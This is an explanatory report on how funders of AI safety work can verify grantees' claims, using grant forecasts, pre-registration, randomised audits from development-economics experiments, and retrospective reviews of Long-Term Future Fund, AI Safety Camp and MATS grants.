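GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes one way to find outsiders. GiveWell posted questions about its grants on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and offered $2,250 in prizes for the most insightful comments. The winners brought in kinds of information its researchers had not seen. A lobbying group might object to this method because opponents of the bill could also read the group's targets.

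### Forecasts with and without the money

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, has tried using its system to produce outside probabilities. In the summer of 2026 it collected 18 open AI safety proposals, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. The system forecast each proposal's chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or the full amount. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants.

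To compare very different projects, FutureSearch asked versions of one question about each: by the end of 2028, would a named outsider take a publicly documented action that required significant resources and relied on the project's new work? Passing citations and social media attention did not count.

| Applicant | Outcome | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
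| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp, a research programme | Recognised safety groups adopt two of the camp's outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus, a research group | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The donation would change the forecast for Timaeus by only three percentage points, though a donor who looked only at the last column would prefer it to AI Safety Camp. According to FutureSearch, further money has less effect because Timaeus's researchers have already received large institutional grants. Per dollar, the forecast rises more than six times as much for the camp as for ControlAI, but a parliamentarian's signature and an adopted piece of research are different kinds of success. FutureSearch warns that the order is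 not a ranking of merit.

These forecasts try to estimate counterfactual impact directly, which neither Lewars's plan nor a Brier score does. But nobody can check the predicted difference between funding levels for a single project. In 2028 it will be clear whether ControlAI has its 250 parliamentarians, but only the forecast for the amount it actually received can be scored. A funder that chose among similar applicants at random could test whether the predicted differences were right on average.

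Until then the forecasts have no track record, and FutureSearch has reasons to present them as useful to donors. It is promoting the tool that produced them, and Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $606,600 to build a benchmark of how well language models forecast world events. FutureSearch also cautions that its system gives too little attention to warning signs that barely affect the chance of success but would matter to a donor.

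### What funders have learned from their own forecasts

Several funders make predictions about their grants, usually without asking the grantee for any. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, each recommendation to a donor includes quantitative predictions, the strongest case against the grant and a plan for tracking its progress.

The practice was less regular when Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined it. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) reported that forecasts were optional and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Townsend's team checked one older set of forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview had forecast. Giving What We Can had started the fund it was reviewing, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

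Checking forecasts only at renewal probably flatters the record, because the grants that went worst are the least likely to come up for renewal.

Open Philanthropy has published much more about its accuracy. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed 2,850 staff forecasts, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217. About half of the events happened, so someone who gave every event the same probability could have scored no better than about 0.25.

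Staff were fairly well calibrated but not very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration added only 0.004 to the score, and the ability to separate likely from unlikely events subtracted 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Prieto's, attributes this to staff making most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Events that staff called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight. A reader of the review suggested that staff who want a grant approved may inflate its chances, and a grantee has an even stronger reason to do so.

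Prieto explains why the figures may be too favorable. The person who writes a forecast usually also decides later whether it came true, so they may pick easy questions or resolve doubtful cases in their own favor. Another 487 forecasts were overdue, many awaiting a renewal decision. Long-range forecasts were as accurate as short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict.

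GiveWell found a similar pattern in 198 resolved forecasts. Events it thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than it expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. Its researchers and the organisations they fund were often too optimistic about how long things would take. GiveWell could not score some forecasts on time because they depended on its own work. For example, it had given a 60% chance that a water programme would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate.

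A single grantee will never have 743 forecasts. Suppose Larkfield registers eight targets a year, gives each a 70% chance of success, and the funder asks questions if four or fewer succeed. If the real chance is only 50%, the funder will catch the overconfidence 64% of the time. If 70% is correct, the funder will still raise a false alarm 19% of the time. A funder can judge calibration across forty grantees in one year, but to judge one grantee it needs several years of targets or a very large error.

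### Does registration change what people report?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to name their main outcome in advance, showed a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on did, and all 25 were registered before publication.

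Registration may have given researchers less freedom to pick a flattering result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, another heart-related measure improved significantly, and without registration the researchers could have presented it as the main finding. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials compared new drugs with more effective treatments, but about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

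The comparison is still between two eras, and drug companies may have had fewer good heart drugs to test in the second. 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so researchers must have registered them part-way through. Registering then could still stop them from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but it is a weaker commitment than a plan written before the work began.

Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so researchers don't need a positive result to get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt.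 A funder could do the equivalent by promising that missing a target will not by itself end the grant.

Ordinary registration does much less, partly because people don't keep to their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified in advance, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. All five journals had endorsed rules against this, but they published only 23 of the 58 correction letters.

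Sports scientists do no better. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 papers from 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the registered studies and 56% of the unregistered ones. In 93 of the 134 registered papers with a hypothesis, the registration contained a different hypothesis or none.

The amount of detail also matters. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) looked for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. One sign of it is a pile-up of results just past the significance threshold. The paper analysed 15,992 test statistics from 314 economics articles about randomised trials. Of these articles, 83 were registered, and 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan.

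Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but articles with a detailed plan showed less of it, at least around the most common significance threshold. The main economics registry requires little information and does not vet what researchers upload, so researchers who register without a plan are nearly as free to p-hack as before. Letting grantees register a goal as vague as "influence AI policy" would probably do as little to prevent gaming.

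Brodeur and colleagues also warn that the benefit might not last if funders or journals required detailed plans, and they call this a variant of Goodhart's law. Researchers who now volunteer a detailed plan may be the careful ones, and others would meet the requirement with plans that committed them to little.

Review before filing could prevent some of that. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry for research on psychic abilities. Its administrators query ambiguous plans, require changes to almost every submission, and let nobody alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The registered studies supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals. Most scientists doubt that these abilities exist, so many of the extra positive results in the unregistered studies were probably false. Watt helped found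 the registry, and the researchers who chose to use it may have been more careful than others. But in an earlier comparison of psychology papers, where the registered studies used ordinary registries with little review, about 68% of results were positive with or without registration.

Not all of this applies to grants. A trial with thousands of patients produces dozens of measures, and some will look good by chance. Larkfield has eight targets and no p-values to manipulate. But it can choose among dozens of activities when it writes its annual report, and leave out the disappointing ones just as a medical researcher can. The most applicable lesson is that somebody has to compare the report with the plan. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, so a funder with forty grantees might need 40 to 280 hours a year. Software may reduce this, and *RegCheck* (2026) presents a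 tool for comparing registrations with finished papers.

### Plans that go out of date

An AI safety plan can become obsolete within six months. A company may withdraw the model on which a technical group promised to test a monitoring method, or a government may shelve the bill that Larkfield wants to amend. If the funder insists on the original plan, the grantee will finish work that nobody needs, but a plan that the grantee can rewrite at any time offers no protection against gaming.

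AI researchers have begun to deal with this by logging their changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in real use. The researchers filed their plan on 6 March, before the model's release. They improved their simulation and filed an amended plan on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the results. Afterwards they found and disclosed two mistakes. They had registered an earlier model's rate as 74 incidents per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting the second mistake made a competing method look better.

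A date stamp shows when somebody changed a plan, but not what they knew at the time. The researchers could avoid looking at the data until they had filed the amendment. Larkfield can't do the same, because it hears how the bill is going every time it talks to the lawyers. So the funder should expect grantees to amend their plans after bad news, and should keep the original target on the record.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a surgical survey, has a format that would suit recording these changes. For every departure from the plan, the researchers will list the original decision, the change, the reason, and the result they would have got under the original plan. If the government shelved the bill in month 5, Larkfield would record the old target (a reporting duty in the bill by month 12, with a 42% chance), the new target (guidance from the regulator by month 15, with a 50% chance),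 and the date of the government's announcement. In month 12 the funder would still mark the old target as missed.

Larkfield should get some credit for updating promptly. Suppose that in month 5 it also lowers the chance of the old target from 42% to 5%. The funder can score each probability for the share of the year that it stood, which gives

(5/12) · 0.42² + (7/12) · 0.05² ≈ 0.075

If Larkfield had waited until month 11 to update, its score would have been 0.16, nearly as bad as the 0.18 for never updating. A group therefore gains little by lowering its odds just before each deadline.

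A grantee can plan for some changes in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that pre-registration can commit people to a set of paths as well as a single one. Larkfield could therefore write at the start that it will turn to the regulator if the bill has not reached committee by month 8. Broad outcomes also remain useful for longer than specific ones. FutureSearch's question about outsiders who stake something on a group's work would still apply if the bill failed, though a group could more easily satisfy it with something unimportant.

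Nobody has much experience with this in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI journals and conferences do not require pre-registration, and argues that they should. It also cites a survey in which researchers said that pre-registration could increase stress and lengthen projects, but still recommended it.

A funder could let Larkfield revise its next few outputs freely, but require a logged amendment for any change to the outcomes it expects in two or three years. If the funder instead shortened every plan to six months, grantees would have to promise papers and meetings again, because few laws pass in that time.

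## Independent audits and what field experiments found

If Larkfield judges whether it met its own targets, a registered plan helps the funder only as far as those judgments are accurate. A retrospective audit checks, after the work ends, what a grant achieved and whether the grantee's reports were true. Economists have studied audits on a large scale in village road projects, factories and town halls.

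### When gaming stops paying

Suppose inflated reports are worth $50,000 to Larkfield, and exposure would cost it a $500,000 renewal from one of its smaller funders. Gaming stops paying when

chance of an audit × chance that the auditor notices × loss if caught > gain

The chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that auditors notice inflation must therefore exceed $50,000 / $500,000, or 10%. The funder has to audit more than one in five grantees if auditors notice inflation half the time, and more than two in five if they notice it a quarter of the time.

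The loss from exposure may be smaller than it looks. If Larkfield had only an even chance of renewal without being exposed, exposure would cost it $250,000 in expectation, and the combined chance would have to exceed 20%. Both figures would also hold if renewal were otherwise certain but the funder forgave half the groups it caught. A group that already expects to lose its grant would lose almost nothing more if an audit exposed it.

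Mistakes by auditors also weaken the deterrent. Suppose auditors notice inflation half the time but also wrongly accuse 10% of the honest groups they visit. Larkfield could then be accused even if it reported honestly, so only the difference of 40 percentage points between the two rates deters it from inflating. The funder now has to audit more than 25% of its grantees instead of 20%, and at that rate one honest group in forty loses its renewal by mistake.

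But other funders may find out. If exposure also cost Larkfield its main grant of $1.5 million, the combined chance would only have to exceed 2.5%. AI safety groups often depend on very few donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the field's finances, estimates that Coefficient Giving's recommendations account for 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. It also reports that Redwood Research, which studies whether AI companies' safety methods work, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The tax filing doesn't explain the fall, and a grant cycle may have ended, but a group in that position has a lot to lose if a major donor stops trusting it.

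### Checking reports and judging impact

An auditor can check whether a grantee's report is true or judge whether the grant did any good. The table shows how much these two tasks differ for three of Larkfield's claims and one from a technical research group.

| Claim | What an auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| We held 80 meetings with officials | The diary, and calls to a sample of the officials | Whether the meetings changed any decision |
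| Eight fellows took government jobs | Start dates, and whether they had offers before the fellowship | Whether they do more good there than someone else would |
| Our clause is in the bill | Dated drafts and emails, and the committee lawyers' account | Whether another group would have supplied a similar clause |
| Our method catches 90% of an AI model's lies in tests | The same code, run again on the same data | Whether the method makes a disaster less likely |

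The work in the middle column is ordinary investigation. One person could probably check Larkfield's main claims in a week or two, mostly without knowing much about AI. The last column depends largely on counterfactual impact, which an auditor can't observe any better than the funder can. Two careful auditors may also disagree about impact, which rules out a useful safeguard, the back-check, in which a second party repeats part of an audit to test the auditor.

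An audit of whether reports are true would, like a surprise check, find Larkfield's records in order, but it would catch a group that described coffees as drafting sessions. The auditor could also ask for facts the report left out, such as how many of Larkfield's twenty recommendations the ministry had adopted.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. The government's audit agency normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken chose some villages at random and told them, before construction began, that the agency was certain to audit their project. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

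To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the materials, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel disappears in honest construction. The team then compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts and found that 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing in villages without a promised audit, and 19.2% in villages with one.

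Depending on the statistical method, the reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Olken's summary figure is 8 points. Villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for that audit when the engineers came. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

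Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural lapses, such as missing receipts or purchases without written bids, and they had little or no evidence that would support a prosecution. In the deterrence formula, the chance of an audit was 100%, but the chance of proving theft was low. How much a village head stood to lose if caught also mattered. An earlier version of Olken's paper estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

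Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Only 30% of all households had such work. Olken thinks this hiring was probably a substitute for stealing, but the officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Larkfield could similarly start inflating its newsletter's readership if auditors checked only its meetings.

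An audit cost about $335, nearly 4% of the average project, and reduced theft by about $468. The same share of a $1.5 million grant would be $57,000, which would pay for a thorough audit. For an average Manifund grant of $26,000, it would be about $1,000, enough for a few phone calls.

Olken also tried getting villagers to monitor the projects. He had hundreds of invitations handed out for the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on the total that went missing. Anonymous comment forms seem to have reduced theft when schools distributed them, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project. A funder that lets Larkfield choose its own referees has the same problem, and would do better to pick them itself from the names in Larkfield's diary.

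*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista 2020), a later paper that builds on the same experiment, found that involving villagers did substantially reduce missing spending in villages that weren't going to be audited, but had no effect in audited ones. People may stop watching when they expect professionals to do it. If a funder announces that it audits its grantees, other researchers may likewise be less inclined to question Larkfield's claims about itself.

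### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies can usually choose their auditor, unlike the village officials in Indonesia. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have their emissions measured three times a year, and under the normal rules each factory hires and pays a private firm to do it. Many factories paid less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors were making up the readings.

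Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other factories paid an average of 24,000.
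- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of factory, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but only 41% did when the colleges measured the same chimneys. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

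The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. Their honesty therefore depended on how they were hired and checked, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms.

The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator rarely closed any factories except the worst offenders. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the drop, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

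Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped, but there was no comparison group to confirm it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. A funder that only took over paying the auditors could not count on an improvement close to 80%.

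Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but the benefits estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

### Town halls in Brazil and Puerto Rico

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It publishes its findings online and sends them to the media, according to EGAP's research brief *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*. By chance, the lottery picked some municipalities more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these repeat selections to examine what happens after an audit. Their sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to Varella (2020)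 in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*.

A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues also modeled how politicians weigh the risks, and concluded from the model that most of the reduction came from fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal action.

In Indonesia, the promise of an audit reduced missing money by about 30%, but that figure measures something different from the 8% in Brazil. Olken compared villages that were certain to be audited with villages that had a 4% chance of an audit. In Brazil, every town in the comparison faced the audit lottery, including those not yet audited. The 8% therefore measures the added effect of having been audited and excludes any corruption that the lottery deterred in all the towns. It also covers only corruption that auditors could find, so a town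 that had learned to hide it better would appear less corrupt.

Mayors may respond to audits more than their staff do. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* examines Brazilian officials below the political level. It found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. Similarly, a grantee's director worries about renewal, but the person who writes up the meetings may have little reason to.

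*Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009) describes how Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s and published the results. When audits are routine, a mayor can often guess whether the findings will appear before or after the next election. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found much less corruption where the audit came before an election. Mayors in those towns were also more likely to be reelected, but later audits found no less corruption there than elsewhere. Voters seem to have rewarded politicians who behaved well before the election and then went back to their old habits.

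If Larkfield knows that auditors always examine the last three months before a grant renewal, it will make sure its work in those months is exemplary. To prevent this, the auditor can pick months at random from the whole grant, and only after those months have ended. The funder should still get the findings before it decides on renewal, because that is when they can affect Larkfield's income.

In a follow-up with data to 2014, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) argue that audits can have unintended effects because mayors also care what other mayors consider acceptable. This could matter among AI safety groups, whose staff mostly know one another. If published audits showed that nearly every group pads its meeting counts, an honest group might conclude that padding is normal.

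### How a checklist discouraged auctions in Chile

Audits in Chile led public bodies to make less use of open auctions, which the government was promoting. A hospital or ministry that needs supplies can hold an auction or sign a contract directly with a supplier, which is less transparent. In 2011 and 2012, the national comptroller decided whom to audit partly based on a secret score for each body's importance. Bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it, but were otherwise similar.

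Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared what the two groups bought and how. Among bodies just above the cutoff, the share of spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Officials justified over half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, an excuse that is hard to check later. Competition fell, and suppliers who had sold to the same body before won more of the contracts.

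The comptroller's checklist explains much of this. It had 53 checks aimed at auctions and only 4 to 7 at direct contracts. In 2015, at the researchers' request, auditors recorded every check they made on 105 contracts. They made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many faults. Officials who ran an auction had more chances to make a mistake. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of the 213 procurement officers who answered a survey thought the overall consequences of a detected fault were at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

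Gerardino and colleagues can't say precisely how much a single audit changed, because many bodies above the cutoff weren't audited and some below it were. Adjusting for this gives a shift of 34 to 49 percentage points, which they consider too uncertain to rely on. The difference between bodies above and below the cutoff also halved in the second year.

An AI safety funder could make the same mistake with registered plans. Suppose Larkfield's plan and report contain 40 precise, dated claims, while another group's contain five. If each claim has a 2% chance of an honest error, an auditor who checks them all has a 55% chance of finding at least one error at Larkfield and a 10% chance at the other group. If the funder judges groups by their number of errors, Larkfield will write a vaguer plan next year.

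To avoid this, the auditor could check five randomly chosen claims from each group and judge how serious any errors are. Gerardino and colleagues suggest similar changes for Chile, such as checking only a sample of the steps in an auction and examining more closely the reasons officials give for avoiding auctions. For grants, the auditor could ask a group with a vague plan why it did not commit to more.

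### Finding an auditor who is independent enough

The Gujarat experiment suggests that Larkfield should neither choose nor pay its auditor. It would be better for the funder to do both, but the programme officer who recommended the grant may not want to hear that it went badly, so the auditor should report to someone else, such as the funder's board or the donor.

Independent experts are harder to find. Suppose forty people know enough to judge a technical group's research. Ten have worked with the group, and twenty of the others get money from the same funder. Some of the remaining ten will one day want a job at the group or a grant from the funder. Choosing the auditor at random prevents the group from picking a friend, but the group may still get one by chance. Auditors may also go easy on a group that could audit them next year.

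Ties like these don't always produce lenient judgements. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI. Anthropic has consistently come first in SaferAI's ratings, but according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times. The ratings may be fair, but readers who know about the ties can't easily be sure.

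Outsiders can do most of the checking. A former journalist or a retired parliamentary clerk could call the officials in Larkfield's diary and compare its drafts with the bill. A programmer from another field could rerun a technical group's tests. Insiders are needed mainly to judge impact and to answer narrower questions, such as whether a result is new. The field's small size therefore hinders audits of impact much more than audits of whether reports are true.

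An outside auditor also needs access to records. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has deliberately reduced its dependence on the field's main funder, but it still needs the AI companies' permission to test their unreleased models. A funder can avoid this problem with a grant agreement that lets auditors see diaries, drafts and raw data, except anything that could endanger people or help someone build a dangerous system.

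Rotating auditors, like rotating judges, guards against leniency but loses knowledge of the grantee. Olken warns that bribery may become easier as officials get to know their auditors, and suggests rotating auditors often. Brazil sends its auditors for only two weeks at a time, partly for this reason. But Duflo and colleagues think that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business. With AI safety grants, friendship between auditor and grantee is a bigger danger than bribery. Checking dates and meetings takes little background knowledge, so the funder would lose little by using a new auditor each time.

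### Checking the auditors and choosing whom to audit

The deterrence formula applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor can save $4,000 worth of work by approving Larkfield's diary without calling anyone, and would lose $30,000 in future fees if caught. To deter this, the chance of being caught must exceed 13%. If the funder back-checks one audit in five, as in Gujarat, the second auditor must notice the missing calls at least two times in three.

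A single funder would have very few back-checks. If it had forty grantees and audited a fifth of them each year, it would back-check one or two of the eight audits. This may be enough to worry an auditor, but too few to keep a bonus for accuracy from mostly rewarding luck. In Gujarat, the colleges could compare many readings from each auditor. Ten funders of this size that shared a pool of auditors would get about sixteen back-checks a year, and no auditor would depend on a single funder. Officials would tire of repeated calls about the same meeting, so the second auditor should call different people from the diary where possible.

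Funders can choose whom to audit by lottery, as Brazil does, and give large grants a higher chance of selection because an audit costs a smaller share of a large grant. Groups that have just had an audit should stay in the draw. If Larkfield knew that it would not be audited again for three years, its chance of getting caught in that time would be zero. A funder may also want to investigate groups it suspects, but it should still run the lottery, because grantees could otherwise escape audits by not looking suspicious. If most audits are drawn by lot, a visit to Larkfield would not imply that anyone suspected it, which matters when its other funders are likely to hear about the visit.

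## Looking back at AI safety grants and paying for results afterwards

Outsiders have rarely checked what AI safety grants achieved, and the field has had nothing like the audits in Gujarat or Brazil. The closest thing to a systematic review covers 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects.

### What became of 23 grants

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web for signs of what each grantee had done since the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds.

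| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. The real share could be from 48% to 74%, depending on what happened to the six grants in the last row, which received over a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but after following up on some grants, he concluded that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A review based on web searches therefore favours grantees who publicise themselves.

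Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He worked from outside the fund and had its published reasons for each grant but not the applications, so he had to judge for himself what counted as "expected". He later estimated that the review contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones.

Outsiders can't check most of Sempere's verdicts, because he showed the full version only to some of the fund's managers. He worried that a bad public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. One of the two examples he published is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The average audience for a video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that its value depends on whether viewers become researchers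 or donors, which is hard to measure.

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) explored what it would take to evaluate whole organisations numerically, but did not produce figures that could rank them. Sempere read congressional testimony by staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research group, and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected policy. He could test an estimate from another group, which researches how to feed people after a nuclear war. That group's model gave a 95% chance that an extra dollar would do more good there than in AI safety. With Sempere's assumptions, the same kind of model gave about 50%.

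### Counting new researchers

Training programmes are easier to follow up because an evaluator can look up what alumni do now. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams for a short research project, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* discloses that both the firm's directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton, who led the work, investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

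Holton tracked 101 participants from three camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something besides their camp project. Holton then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

A survey produced a different result. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them into the field. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed career, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton settled on an estimate of 5–10%, which implies a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

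Excluding experienced people guards against Larkfield's trick of admitting fellows who already had a job offer. But the assessment has no comparison group, such as applicants whom the camp narrowly rejected, so it cannot rule out that some of the eight would have entered the field anyway. It also does not measure the quality of their research. In the discussion that followed, Holton first put the camp's output at about 333 years of research per $1 million. After a reader objected, Holton cut the figure to about 75 by discounting later years and counting only half the recruits.

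MATS, a larger research fellowship, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the replies, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

### What the funders have published

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives MATS as an example of an early grant that succeeded. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and recent ones have had around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive discloses in a footnote that his wife now works at MATS.

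Coefficient Giving chose the letter's examples from its successes, so a donor can't tell from them how many similar grants achieved nothing. The funder's technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million. Reviewing a random sample of twenty would be a manageable start.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which housed it. Sempere's review covers about 2% of that money. One of the fund's managers said in 2024 that it had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains why the managers are stepping back but doesn't assess what their grants achieved. There seems to be no public retrospective from 2025 or 2026.

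A retrospective would still be useful to donors, because the closing announcement attributes the fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and some of them still make grants elsewhere, including through Lightcone Commons. The new team running the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports that include impact assessment, the first by the end of 2026.

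Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, after granting more than $3.5 million. It has published an annual report for 2025 and plans a final one, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* and *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. These are Longview's own accounts of its work.

Giving What We Can has examined both funds from outside, but it looked more at how they chose grants than at what the grants achieved. Townsend had an average of about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning, and saw only part of the reasoning behind many grants. He recommended both funds but could not say which would make better use of another dollar. In 2026 the charity wanted to evaluate more grantmakers that work on global catastrophes, but its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that only one of the eight it approached, a fund for nuclear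 weapons policy, was available and ready.

Commenters on the Long-Term Future Fund's record have suggested spending around 2% of a fund's money on outside evaluation, which would have come to about $700,000 for everything that fund ever granted. A cheaper proposal was to email grantees a form quoting the promises in their application, ask them how each promise turned out, and have an auditor check a random few of the answers.

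### Judging a funder by its best grants

Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose AI safety projects to support. When it asked donors to fund another year in 2026, it argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value because a few grants produce most of the benefit.

Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors helped start in 2023 with $143,000. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had bought a stake, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting to date.

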